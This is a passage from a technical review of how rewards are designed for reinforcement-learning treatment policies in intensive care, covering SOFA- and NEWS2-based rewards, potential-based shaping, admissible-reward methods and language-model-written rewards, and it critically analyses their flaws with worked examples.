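SOFA was designed to describe how sick a patient is, so it counts the need for drugs to support the circulation as a sign that the circulation is failing. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg without drugs scores 1 point. Norepinephrine at up to 0.1 µg per kg per minute scores 3 and a higher dose scores 4, whatever the pressure. This is sensible for a doctor reading the chart, since a patient with normal pressure on a high dose is very sick. But when a program chooses the dose and its reward is based on SOFA, the treatment itself lowers the reward.

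The SOFA score of the invented patient above rose from 7 to 9 in the first four hours only because her doctors started norepinephrine, which raised her cardiovascular score from 1 to 3. The reward fell by 0.25 even though her organs had not deteriorated.

The same loop can also reward stopping a drug that the patient needs. Suppose a patient on a low dose of norepinephrine has a pressure of 70 mmHg, which would drop to 50 without the drug. Stopping it moves the cardiovascular score from 3 to 1, so the SOFA part of the reward rises by 0.25 while the patient goes into shock. The smooth version by Liu and colleagues happens to reduce this problem. It still includes the drug doses, but an untreated pressure of 50 mmHg scores 4 instead of 1, so stopping norepinephrine in this patient would no longer improve the score.

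The loop is weak in the 2017 reward. The 0.25 points are worth less than one percentage point of survival, and a fall in lactate of 0.13 mmol/L would offset them. Moving from a low dose to a high one lowers the reward by at most another 0.125. In the reward that Wu and colleagues used, the guideline penalty should outweigh the loop in the cases that matter most, because their guidelines require doctors to start or increase a vasopressor if blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg after fluids, and breaking that rule carries a penalty of 10.

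The trained policies' behavior is consistent with a weak loop. Raghu and colleagues' policy gave vasopressors sparingly, but so did the doctors in their records. The medDreamer policy, which Xu and colleagues trained on the same kind of reward, used moderate vasopressor doses more often than doctors did. Wu and colleagues made the most direct check by counting how often each policy gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid to patients with blood pressure below 55 mmHg.

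| Policy | Share of treatments that were extreme underdosing |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors | 0.35% |
| Survival reward, after the AI Clinician | 0.53% |
| Neural network after Raghu and colleagues | 0.67% |
| Language model of Wu and colleagues | 0.08% |

The network modelled on Raghu and colleagues' work withheld treatment about twice as often as doctors. But the AI Clinician, which had no SOFA term in its reward, did so nearly as often as the network, so the loop can explain little of the network's difference from doctors. The policies also differ in their learning methods, and the events are rare.

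The loop from treatment to reward is much stronger in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for comparing learning methods. Each simulated patient is fitted to the records of one real patient. For sepsis, the reward at every moment is the negative of the SOFA score, minus a penalty for the vasopressor dose, which Wang and colleagues added to discourage needlessly aggressive use. The SOFA score also rises with the dose, because they followed its clinical definition and graded the cardiovascular system by vasopressor dose alone, with steps at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 µg per kg per minute.

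A program in MedGym is therefore penalized twice for giving the drug, and the penalties continue for as long as the drug runs. The 2017 formula penalizes only the change in score, and offsets that penalty when the drug stops. MedGym also leaves blood pressure out of the state of its sepsis patients, which consists of bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, lactate and two measures of oxygen. In Wang and colleagues' equations for these patients, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, and have no benefit. A neural network corrects the equations to fit each patient's record, and any reason to give the drug would have to come from that correction.

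This affects the evaluation as well as the training, because Wang and colleagues also use the SOFA score to judge the finished policies. A policy can lower its average score by healing organs or by giving less vasopressor. They present MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms and say that it cannot establish how real patients would respond to untried treatments. But a sepsis task in which the main drug for shock has almost no visible benefit seems a poor test even for comparing algorithms.

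SOFA-2, the 2025 revision of the score, changes the dose grades but still scores the circulation by how much vasopressor the patient receives. A reward built from it therefore still depends partly on the vasopressor doses the agent chooses. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the cardiovascular component or by scoring blood pressure directly, but blood pressure is the measurement that vasopressors correct most easily.

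### An early-warning score and the length of a stay

Luo and colleagues proposed a reward based on NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score 2, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The score adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, to a maximum of 20. They cite studies suggesting NEWS2 may work better than SOFA in managing sepsis. They scaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it from the reward at every step, with a further −1 if the patient died and nothing added for survival.

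NEWS2 does not include vasopressor doses, so a reward based on it does not penalize starting a vasopressor. Instead, it favors vasopressor use, because raising systolic pressure from 90 to 111 mmHg removes 3 points from the score and adds 0.15 to the reward at every step, regardless of the dose needed.

More seriously, the reward subtracts the score at every step, so patients who live longer accumulate a larger penalty. If a patient's NEWS2 stays at 8 out of 20, each step subtracts 0.4. The total depends slightly on whether the last step includes this penalty as well as the outcome term, as it does in Luo and colleagues' formula.

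| Patient with a steady NEWS2 of 8 | Last step includes the charge | Last step counts only the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies at step 6 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Survives to step 18 | −7.2 | −6.8 |

Either way, the return of the patient who survives three days is more than twice as negative as that of the patient who dies on the first day. Death subtracts 1 from the return and each further step subtracts 0.4, so at this score dying gives a higher return than spending more than 10 hours in the same condition. Recovery does not always reverse the order. A survivor whose score averages 4 over 18 steps has a return of −3.6, slightly lower than that of the patient who died.

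Luo and colleagues describe the scaled score as a probability of death, and say that this keeps the focus on mortality and removes the need to tune weights. But the sum of these scores is not a probability, since 18 steps at 40% add up to 7.2. The formula also still weights severity against death, because it sets death at 1 and each step at up to 1. This makes four hours at a NEWS2 of 8 as bad as a 40% chance of dying. The average return of the doctors in their test set was −4.39. Even if every patient had died, deaths would account for only 1 of those points, so the reward mostly measures how long patients stayed and how high their scores were.

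No source shows a policy that learned to hasten death under this reward. A policy may have few chances to do so if it can change only fluids and vasopressors and must stay close to doctors' practice. But the reward gives it little incentive to avoid a risky treatment for a patient who faces a long illness. The SOFA and lactate reward largely avoids this problem because it is based on changes in those measurements. If a patient's measurements stay the same for 18 steps, the total penalty is at most 0.45, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 30.

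### Staying within a target range

Lower SOFA and NEWS2 scores are nearly always better, but many measurements are healthiest in a middle range. For example, too little oxygen harms the organs, and too much can injure the lungs. Designers reward the program when such measurements stay within a set range.

Xu and colleagues used this kind of reward for mechanical ventilation, with 21,595 patients from the Philips database. At each step, the program earned a fixed bonus if oxygen saturation was between 94% and 98%, and lost half that amount otherwise. A similar term covered mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. The upper limits help because the program gains nothing by pushing oxygen saturation as high as possible. The sharp cutoffs are less helpful because a saturation of 93% receives the same penalty as one of 70%, so the program gets no credit for raising a badly ill patient's saturation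 from 70% to 90%.

MedGym has a gentler version for patients with acute low blood pressure. The reward is 1 for a mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg and declines smoothly outside that range, to a minimum of −2. Wang and colleagues subtract up to 0.8 for the vasopressor dose, in proportion to its square, and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above 2. At 58 mmHg the pressure term is still 0.69, so bringing the patient up to 65 gains only 0.31. A program maximizing only the immediate reward would leave the pressure at 58 if correcting it took more than about 63% of the maximum dose. Leaving it there may be reasonable or dangerous, depending on the patient, but the designer's single coefficient for the dose sets the same threshold for every patient.

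The two teams also set different blood pressure ranges. A pressure of 67 mmHg earns the full bonus in MedGym and a penalty in medDreamer. The trials that Komorowski and colleagues cited found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, so neither team can justify its range by claiming better survival.

A bonus at every step can favor longer trajectories, which is the opposite of the problem with NEWS2. In the ventilation reward, good readings add bonuses until the trajectory ends, so taking a patient off the ventilator two days early loses two days of bonuses. Whether delay increases the total reward depends on how large the bonuses are compared with the reward for survival. MedGym avoids the problem by running its simulations for a fixed time.

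Wu and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models a simulator that predicted how a patient would respond to each dose. Four people with medical training checked 241 patient episodes and found overdosing failures in 7% to 10% of them, depending on the model. In these failures, the models chose doses for a quick recovery in blood pressure without accounting for the later harm from too much drug or fluid. The result shows that choosing treatments for their short-term effects can easily lead to overtreatment, although it is not an example of a policy exploiting a target-range reward, because these models had not been trained on one. Wu and colleagues also trained a language model with survival and guidelines in its reward, and it failed this way in 0.8% of episodes.

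### Paying for a lower risk of death

A designer can fit the reward's weights to data instead of choosing them by hand. In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) set aside part of their MIMIC-III data to fit a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital. They then used the estimate at each step as a penalty. The records thus determine how much lactate or kidney function matters, and the goal remains survival. Having a penalty at every step suited their planning method, which simulated only 20 hours ahead and so would seldom have reached the final outcome.

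The cost was the log odds of the risk *p*, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rather than the risk itself. The log odds are 0 at a risk of 50%, −1.39 at 20% and −4.60 at 1%. This scale is convenient for fitting a model but distorts choices between treatments with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one treatment leaves every patient with a 20% risk of death, while another leaves half of them with a 1% risk and the other half with 45%. The second has an average risk of 23%, so three more patients in every hundred die. But its average log odds are −2.40, compared with −1.39 for the first, so a program minimising this cost would choose it. Using the risk itself as the cost would avoid this mistake.

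Adding the log odds over time causes another problem. Parbhoo and colleagues say that the sum quantifies a patient's odds of dying over the period, but the total for a patient with a steady 20% risk falls with every extra step. Above 50% the log odds are positive, so every extra step adds to the penalty, which again favours a short trajectory for the sickest patients. Parbhoo and colleagues looked a fixed five steps ahead, which limits this problem.

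A fitted risk model can also pick up confounding by indication from the records. Sicker patients receive more vasopressors, so a model that has the dose among its inputs may treat the drug itself as harmful. A reward built from that model would then recreate the vasopressor loop, which would be harder to notice because no designer wrote it down.

Parbhoo and colleagues remarked that there is little clinical literature on what to optimise in sepsis. Choosing a reward was easier for HIV, which they studied in the same paper, because doctors already judge HIV treatment by the amount of virus in the blood and the count of the immune cells that the virus destroys. They rewarded a low amount of virus and a high cell count. Sepsis has no laboratory value that reflects the disease as directly.

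### The case for scores

The most obvious reason to use scores despite these faults is that they provide more feedback. Parbhoo and colleagues had 18,200 sepsis patients with an average of 13 steps each, so a survival reward gives a program 18,200 informative numbers to learn from, while a score gives it about 237,000. The true gain is smaller because neighbouring steps from one patient resemble each other, but a score still gives the program feedback on the first day about how that day went.

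Survival is hardly usable as a reward in groups where few patients die. Only 1.83% of the patients in the heparin study died, so a program trained on survival alone would have received nearly the same reward for every dose. SOFA scores still differed between patients who recovered quickly and those who did not. Liu and colleagues estimate that their best policy would reduce mortality to 0.74%, but this only weakly supports the reward, because their evaluation counts a doctor's treatment as good when SOFA improved in enough of the steps.

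Intensive care doctors also know these scores, so they can look at a trajectory and judge whether its rewards make sense. This is much harder when a neural network produces the rewards. Simple arithmetic on published formulas revealed most of the faults described in this section, which is an argument for writing rewards as explicit formulas.

Patients with higher SOFA scores and higher lactate die more often, and a patient whose organs are recovering is usually on the way to leaving alive. But a measure that predicts death when it varies naturally between patients may stop predicting it once a program tries to change it. One measure can also improve while another worsens. In MedGym, letting policies choose when to intervene slightly lowered the average SOFA score, both for policies fitted to one patient and for policies fitted to groups of similar patients. The share of time patients spent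 with lactate below 4 mmol/L also fell, from 97.5% to 96.0% for the first kind of policy and from 91.5% to 88.4% for the second. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, but a reward based only on SOFA would have counted the change as an improvement in both cases.

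## Ways to repair a hand-written reward

Most faults in score-based rewards arise because a program can collect intermediate points without making patients more likely to survive. Researchers in reinforcement learning have had a general, proven remedy for this since 1999. But the proof takes the original reward as given, so they have also looked for ways to work with rewards whose weights are uncertain.

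### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. Their method starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, for instance a higher one for a healthier patient. At each step the program receives, on top of the original reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from discounting, the program gains points when the patient moves to a better state and loses the same number when the patient moves back. Over a trajectory of T steps, the terms in the middle cancel:

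[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of the extra rewards, only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first state is the same whatever treatment follows, and the designer sets the potential to 0 once the trajectory is over. The sum is therefore −Φ(s₀) for every possible course of treatment.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values, which gives the same equation for the shaped reward. The new Q-value of each treatment is therefore the old one minus Φ(s). Since all treatments in a state lose the same amount, their order and the gaps between them stay the same. The amount by which a policy falls short of the best one is also unchanged.

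In the invented blood pressure example, a bonus of 30 for reaching 65 mmHg made the high dose look better than the low one, although fewer patients survived on it. To turn the bonus into a potential, the designer sets Φ to 30 for a pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and to 0 for lower pressures and after the outcome. Reaching the target then adds 0.99 × 30 = 29.7. One step later, when the outcome arrives, the program loses 30, which is also 29.7 after discounting. The two amounts cancel, so the Q-values return to 69.3 for the low dose and 59.4 for the high dose, and the low dose ranks higher however large the bonus is. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the program keeps the bonus and the original fault returns.

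Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the best policy worse in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment. Ng's group traced several well-known failures to such rewards. Klassen describes one in which researchers taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point.

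The best potential is the true value of each state, because then the program has almost nothing left to learn. Nobody knows that value for sepsis, but Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death instead.

How much shaping helps depends on the learning method. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as starting Q-learning from different initial values. It therefore gives a head start to a program that learns by gradual updates. The AI Clinician instead used policy iteration to find the exact best policy for a model estimated from the records, so a potential defined on the same 750 states would have left all its recommendations unchanged. The 848 mL of fluid recommended for the woman recovering from bypass surgery would still have been based on six patients, because shaping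 adds no evidence about which treatments keep people alive.

### A cycle that earns points

The SOFA and lactate reward of 2017 is not potential-based, as Riachi and colleagues point out, and its lactate term departs furthest from that form. The table compares the lactate term, −2 × tanh(change in lactate), with a potential of −1.5 points per mmol/L, ignoring discounting. In the example, a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four.

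| Hour | Lactate (mmol/L) | 2017 formula | Potential-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | | |
| 4 | 6 | −2.00 | −6.0 |
| 8 | 5 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 12 | 4 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 16 | 3 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 20 | 2 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| Total | | **+4.09** | **0** |

After a dangerous day, the patient ends where she started but with 4.1 more points than a patient whose lactate stayed at 2. In that reward, 4.1 points are worth about 14 percentage points of survival. The extra points arise because tanh compresses the changes in lactate. To limit the influence of extreme readings, a designer can instead apply tanh to the lactate level and use the result as the potential. The rewards then cancel whenever lactate returns to its starting level.

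The SOFA term comes much closer to the correct form. It is the difference between two scores and lacks only the discount factor, which changes the reward by about 0.01 points per step for a patient with a score of 8. But it lets patients keep their points at the end, so someone whose score falls from 10 to 4 keeps 0.75 points, or about 2.5 percentage points of survival. Riachi and colleagues also criticize a reward by Peng and colleagues, which penalizes any rise in the log odds of death, because it is not potential-based. They add that the predicted risk assumes doctors will keep treating the patient as they did in the records, which is no longer true once a new policy takes over.

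### When the original reward is wrong

Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy is bad. If the original reward is survival at 90 days, the shaped version still treats all survivors alike and rewards postponing a certain death. It also still penalizes early doses of fluid when a man with advanced lung cancer dies. As Xu and colleagues argue in *medR*, preserving the best policy is valuable only if mortality already defines ideal behavior.

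Shaping also cannot express a preference for gentler treatment, because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Later versions of the theorem let the potential depend on time or on the treatment, but they have the same purpose. An added reward that makes the program choose a lower dose than it otherwise would has changed the best policy. A designer who wants that change has to decide how much a lower dose is worth compared with survival, and no theorem determines that value.

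### Leaving the weights open

One response is to postpone choosing the reward weights. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that data alone cannot settle what to optimize, because patients and doctors weigh symptoms against side effects differently. Since asking each patient for exact weights is slow and unreliable, they compute the best policy for every possible weighting and report which weightings favor each treatment, an approach they call "inverse preference elicitation".

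With two goals, the combined reward is (1 − δ) times the first plus δ times the second, where δ runs from 0 to 1. At the last decision, each treatment's value changes linearly with δ, and the best treatment is the one with the highest value at a given δ. In one illustration, the values of four treatments give the following ranges of δ.

| Treatment | Value if only the first goal counts | Value if only the second counts | Best when δ is |
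| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Doctors can discard D without discussing preferences, because B does better on both goals. For a patient whose δ is near 0.43, A and B are about equally good, so the choice can be based on cost or convenience. For earlier decisions, the method works backwards and tracks how the best later choice changes with δ.

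Lizotte and colleagues applied this to schizophrenia, with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life as the three goals. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, gives an example of what the advice could be: a patient should take a certain treatment if they would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of better functioning.

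In the blood pressure example, the high dose raises the chance of reaching the target by 40 percentage points and lowers the chance of survival by 5. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks reaching 65 mmHg is worth a loss of at least 12.5 percentage points in the chance of survival, and presumably few people do. A doctor can judge that trade-off much more easily than a bonus of 30.

The method would be harder to use in intensive care. Lizotte and colleagues designed it for randomized trials, whose data have little of the confounding found in hospital records. Many patients with sepsis are also too ill to express a preference, so somebody else would have to express one for them.

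When a program uses several rewards, any of them can still be wrong. Riachi and colleagues discuss a program by Cheng and colleagues that decided when to order blood tests, using separate rewards for SOFA, information gained, treatments started and cost. A blood test cannot change a patient's SOFA score. But doctors test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores tend to stay high, so frequent testing looks harmful in the records. Cheng and colleagues set the priorities among the four goals to make the program order about as many tests as doctors did, which means they copied current practice.

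### Rewards that the records can test

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features and limit the weights to those that lead to a policy the records can support. They call a set of weights admissible if the resulting policy's estimated value is within a chosen factor of the value of the doctors' own decisions and the lower confidence bound on that estimate is not too far below the estimate itself. If a designer's weights are inadmissible, an algorithm searches for the nearest admissible ones.

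The first test reflects Prasad and colleagues' view that when a reward leads to treatment very unlike what doctors do, the most likely explanation is that the designer left out an important constraint. The second test is practical, because it is hard to justify treating patients with a policy that nobody can evaluate.

They tried this on the decision to take patients off a ventilator, with hourly data from 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions. The reward had three penalties: one for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, one for having to put the breathing tube back in, and one for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. To measure how well the records supported each policy, they computed an effective sample size from the importance weights ρ:

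N_eff = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

If all patients have equal weight, this is the number of patients, and if one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

| Penalty in the starting reward | Corrected weights (time, tube, vital signs) | Effective sample before correction | Effective sample after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the ventilator only | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Putting the tube back only | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
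| Abnormal vital signs only | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 79.9 | 95.6 |

The effective sample grew in every case. In the first row, a reward that penalizes only time on the ventilator led to a policy that was almost impossible to evaluate from the records. Even the evaluation of the corrected version rests on the equivalent of 13 patients, out of 3,883 admissions set aside for testing. The correction in the third row also looks odd, because the weight of −0.06 turns the penalty for putting the tube back into a small reward. A doctor would reject that at once, and a designer could prevent it by constraining the sign of each weight.

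The corrected weights also reflect the doctors' habits. Most of the admissible rewards put a large weight on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favors leaving patients on it. Prasad and colleagues say that doctors tend to err on the side of waiting too long and that the admissible set may reveal this bias. If a designer chose weights to correct the bias, the method would pull them back towards it. The method did better in a simulator of HIV treatment, where the true reward was known. It moved equal starting weights of 0.33 on the virus and on the immune cells to 0.11 and 0.57, close to the true values of 0.1 and 0.5. But the simulated expert had learned from the true reward, so staying close to the expert also meant staying close to that reward. This may not hold for doctors in a hospital.

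### Testing a policy under other weightings

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) kept the uncertainty about the reward weights and used it to test finished policies. They studied ventilator settings in 1,118 Covid-19 admissions from a database of 25 Dutch intensive care units. The program chose the oxygen concentration and the PEEP, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. The reward at each step depended on changes in how well the lungs took up oxygen and cleared carbon dioxide. The final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

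Nobody knows the right balance between the step rewards and the final one, so Roggeveen and colleagues tried six weighting factors from 0.25 to 8. They trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under the weighting used to train them. The researchers then evaluated each of those under the other five weightings, and 44% failed.

This test is easy to run, and it eliminated 7,547 policies that a conventional study might have reported as successes. It is weaker evidence for the 9,635 that passed, because all six evaluations used the same patients, and with so many candidates some will pass by luck. If both the step rewards and the final reward leave out the same thing, no weighting of the two will reveal it. Roggeveen and colleagues state that the method needs each component to be clinically desirable by itself. They also describe a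 model that was biased against one combination of moderately high PEEP and very high oxygen, even though its policies passed with results in the top tenth. They concluded that a good score was not enough and that doctors should also inspect the policies.

One of the two policies from each model could change PEEP and oxygen by only one level at a time. This restriction limits how much harm a bad reward can cause in an hour, though it does not repair the reward. It also prevents a large change when a patient suddenly needs one, so Roggeveen and colleagues accept that doctors will sometimes do better than the restricted policy.

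### Rewards written by a language model

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical records. They want researchers to benchmark and publish rewards, and to get credit for them as research in their own right. Xu and colleagues treat reward design as a research problem in *medR* (2026). They have a language model do most of the design, then measure its proposals to choose among them.

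The researchers first give the language model the average and spread of each measurement in the records, how often it is missing, and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model then picks the seven most useful measurements. The researchers repeat this, keep the measurements that appear in at least 60% of the runs, and have clinicians check them. For sepsis, the final list was SOFA, lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure, heart rate and base excess, a measure of acid in the blood. The researchers instructed the model to leave out measurements that directly reflect treatment, but SOFA does reflect it, because the score counts the vasopressor dose.

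The model then writes 20 candidate rewards as computer code, all in the form

r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ is higher when measurements are closer to normal. In Xu and colleagues' printed sample for sepsis, a mean pressure of 75 mmHg gets the full score of 1, and 57 or 93 mmHg gets 0.61. A reading's weight falls to 37% after six hours. The whole potential also halves every 48 hours, which is meant to discourage long stays. C is a penalty that rises with the dose. Xu and colleagues prove that this penalty breaks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They break it deliberately, so that the program chooses the gentler of two treatments with the same result.

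Three measures, all calculated from recorded trajectories, decide between the candidates:

- The survival measure is the correlation between a trajectory's total reward and a score for how the patient did.
- The confidence measure is higher when trajectories with fresher readings receive more reward.
- The competence measure is the correlation between the reward and improvement in the patient's measurements, after a deduction for the dose.

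An algorithm discards any candidate that another one beats on all three, and picks the remaining candidate closest to a perfect result.

The survival measure is flawed because it can score a survivor who recovers lower than one who stays sick. It gives 1 point for survival plus the share of steps in which SOFA was less than 2 points above or below its admission value. A survivor whose SOFA stays at 8 from admission scores 2, while one who quickly recovers from 8 to 3 scores not much more than 1. Xu and colleagues describe the SOFA part as a check for rising SOFA, so the formula may not be what they intended.

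### What the medR reward adds up to

Xu and colleagues deliberately left survival out of the reward because they consider death too noisy a signal to learn from. They used survival only to rank the candidates. Apart from the dose penalty, the potential is the whole reward, whereas Ng and colleagues used a potential to help a program learn from another reward. Because the potential's intermediate terms still cancel, it rewards the program only for the patient's condition at the last step.

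With the settings in the printed sample, that reward is small. By hour 72, time decay reduces the potential to 35% and discounting reduces it to 49% of that, so the difference between the worst and best possible final condition is worth 0.17 points. The lowest dose of vasopressor carries a penalty of 0.0625 points an hour. The penalty for three hours at that dose at the start of the stay is therefore larger than the most the program could gain by hour 72.

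Xu and colleagues say that the time decay forces the program to stabilize patients early. This is true only if recovery ends the trajectory. If the data run to hour 72 regardless, a patient who recovers at hour 6 and one who recovers at hour 70 earn the same from the potential. Death also ends a trajectory early, so a patient who dies can earn more than one who recovers. In an invented example, a patient who dies at hour 12 with a potential of 0.3 earns 0.22 points, while one who is well at hour 72 with a potential of 0.9 earns 0.15, before any deduction for drugs.

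The printed code is a sample, and the reward behind the published results may differ from it. Training with batch-constrained Q-learning also kept the policies close to what doctors did, which left little room to withhold treatment on a large scale. In the sepsis records, the chosen reward had a correlation of 0.68 with the survival score, compared with 0.44 for a version without the potential-based form. But that correlation reflects which patients did well under their doctors' care. Survivors probably needed fewer drugs, and if so, the dose cost alone would produce some of the correlation.

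### How medR performed

Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis, on mechanical ventilation with 2,168 patients from the Philips database, and on continuous dialysis with 857 patients from Amsterdam. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling. To put the policies on one scale, they scored all of them with rewards from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in training. The table gives the estimates with 95% confidence intervals.

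| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (doctors' own decisions) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Step rewards only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Both | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
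| Assigned by a language model | −17.9 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.7 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −39.0 (−52.6 to −25.3) |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

For sepsis, medR's value was −12.37 against −54.50 for doctors, which Xu and colleagues report as a 77.3% improvement. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every return would raise the improvement to 93% without changing the policies.

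The comparison with other rewards is more informative, and medR's lead over them is mostly small. In sepsis, a reward based only on SOFA reached −13.12, and its interval overlaps medR's. In dialysis, the intervals for all learned policies overlap heavily, and the survival reward came within a quarter of a point of medR. Ventilation was the only case where medR clearly beat all three hand-written rewards.

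It is also suspicious that every learned policy did so much better than doctors. In dialysis, even the worst one more than halved the doctors' deficit. Either any reward leads to far better dialysis than Dutch intensive care doctors provide, or the evaluation favors learned policies for some other reason. The scoring could be responsible, because it measures only how well each policy does by DeepSeek-R1's standard, which nobody has checked against patients' outcomes. Importance sampling could also be responsible. With 1-hour steps and policies that match doctors' choices about a quarter of the time, hardly any patient's treatment would match a policy for long, and Xu and colleagues do not report an effective sample size.

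They also measured how often each policy chose the same treatment as the doctors of patients who survived. In sepsis, the policy trained with medR matched the doctors in 27.7% of steps, compared with 27.5% for the SOFA reward and 25.4% for the survival reward. The gain over SOFA is much smaller than the variation between training runs. For dialysis doses the gain was larger, with 66.4% agreement for medR and 56.5% for the best hand-written reward, although those figures varied by 8 to 12 points between runs. Across all dialysis patients, where the runs varied less, agreement was 66.0% and 60.4%. Agreement is at best a safety check, because a policy that copied doctors perfectly would score 100% without improving treatment.

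Policies trained on the hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's. This is the expected result of penalizing doses, and it shows that the penalty had an effect. These records are not enough to determine whether the lower doses would have been better for the patients.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model assign rewards directly, without a formula. The model was given a patient's whole trajectory, including whether the patient lived, and divided 15 points for survival or −15 for death among the steps it rated most important. In sepsis, the resulting policy agreed with doctors less than any other policy did, and its agreement on dialysis doses was 50.6%, almost 16 percentage points below medR's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because when a patient had died, the model tended to rate decisions throughout the trajectory as faulty. They conclude that language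 models are unsuited to this role.

Their own estimates are less one-sided. In ventilation, the directly assigned rewards led to a value of −20.7, which is better than that of any hand-written reward, and its interval overlaps medR's. The researchers also assigned these rewards with a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, but used the much stronger GPT-5 to test whether a language model could write reward code without medR's instructions. A stronger model might assign credit better, and so might a model given a different task, such as grading a patient's whole course from the discharge summary.

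## Rewards that reflect how sick the patient already was

Confounding by indication can bias what a program learns even when the reward has a sensible goal and weights, because sicker patients get more treatment and have worse outcomes. Neither potential-based shaping nor better weights can remove this bias.

### A drug that does nothing

Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. With or without it, 40% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild patients die.

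| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Overall, treated patients die at more than twice the rate of untreated ones. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average return is 32 with the drug and 68 without it. A program whose state left out severity would estimate that withholding the drug raises the average return by 36 points.

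Comparing patients who were similarly sick removes the error. Within each row of the table, treated and untreated patients die at the same rate, so a program whose inputs include severity gives both choices the same Q-value.

Hospital records measure severity imperfectly, though. Suppose the chart classifies four in five patients correctly, while the doctors at the bedside know the truth and treat accordingly. The same 200 patients then look like this to the program:

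| Severity according to the chart | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 26 of 68 (38%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Mild | 8 of 32 (25%) | 8 of 68 (12%) |

The gap is now 13 percentage points in each row, down from 18 before any adjustment. Adjusting with a chart that is correct for 80% of patients removes only about a quarter of the bias, so the program would still withhold the drug from everyone.

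### How well adjustment works in intensive care

Vasopressor use shows the same pattern. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, studied MIMIC-IV patients who started norepinephrine for septic shock. Of those who received only norepinephrine in the first hours, 38.1% died in hospital, compared with 53.8% of those whose doctors added vasopressin, a second vasopressor. But the vasopressin group was already sicker when shock began, with higher lactate and a median vasopressor dose of 0.38 µg per kg per minute, versus 0.15. After adjustment for 24 measurements, the estimated difference in mortality was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.8 to +5.5.

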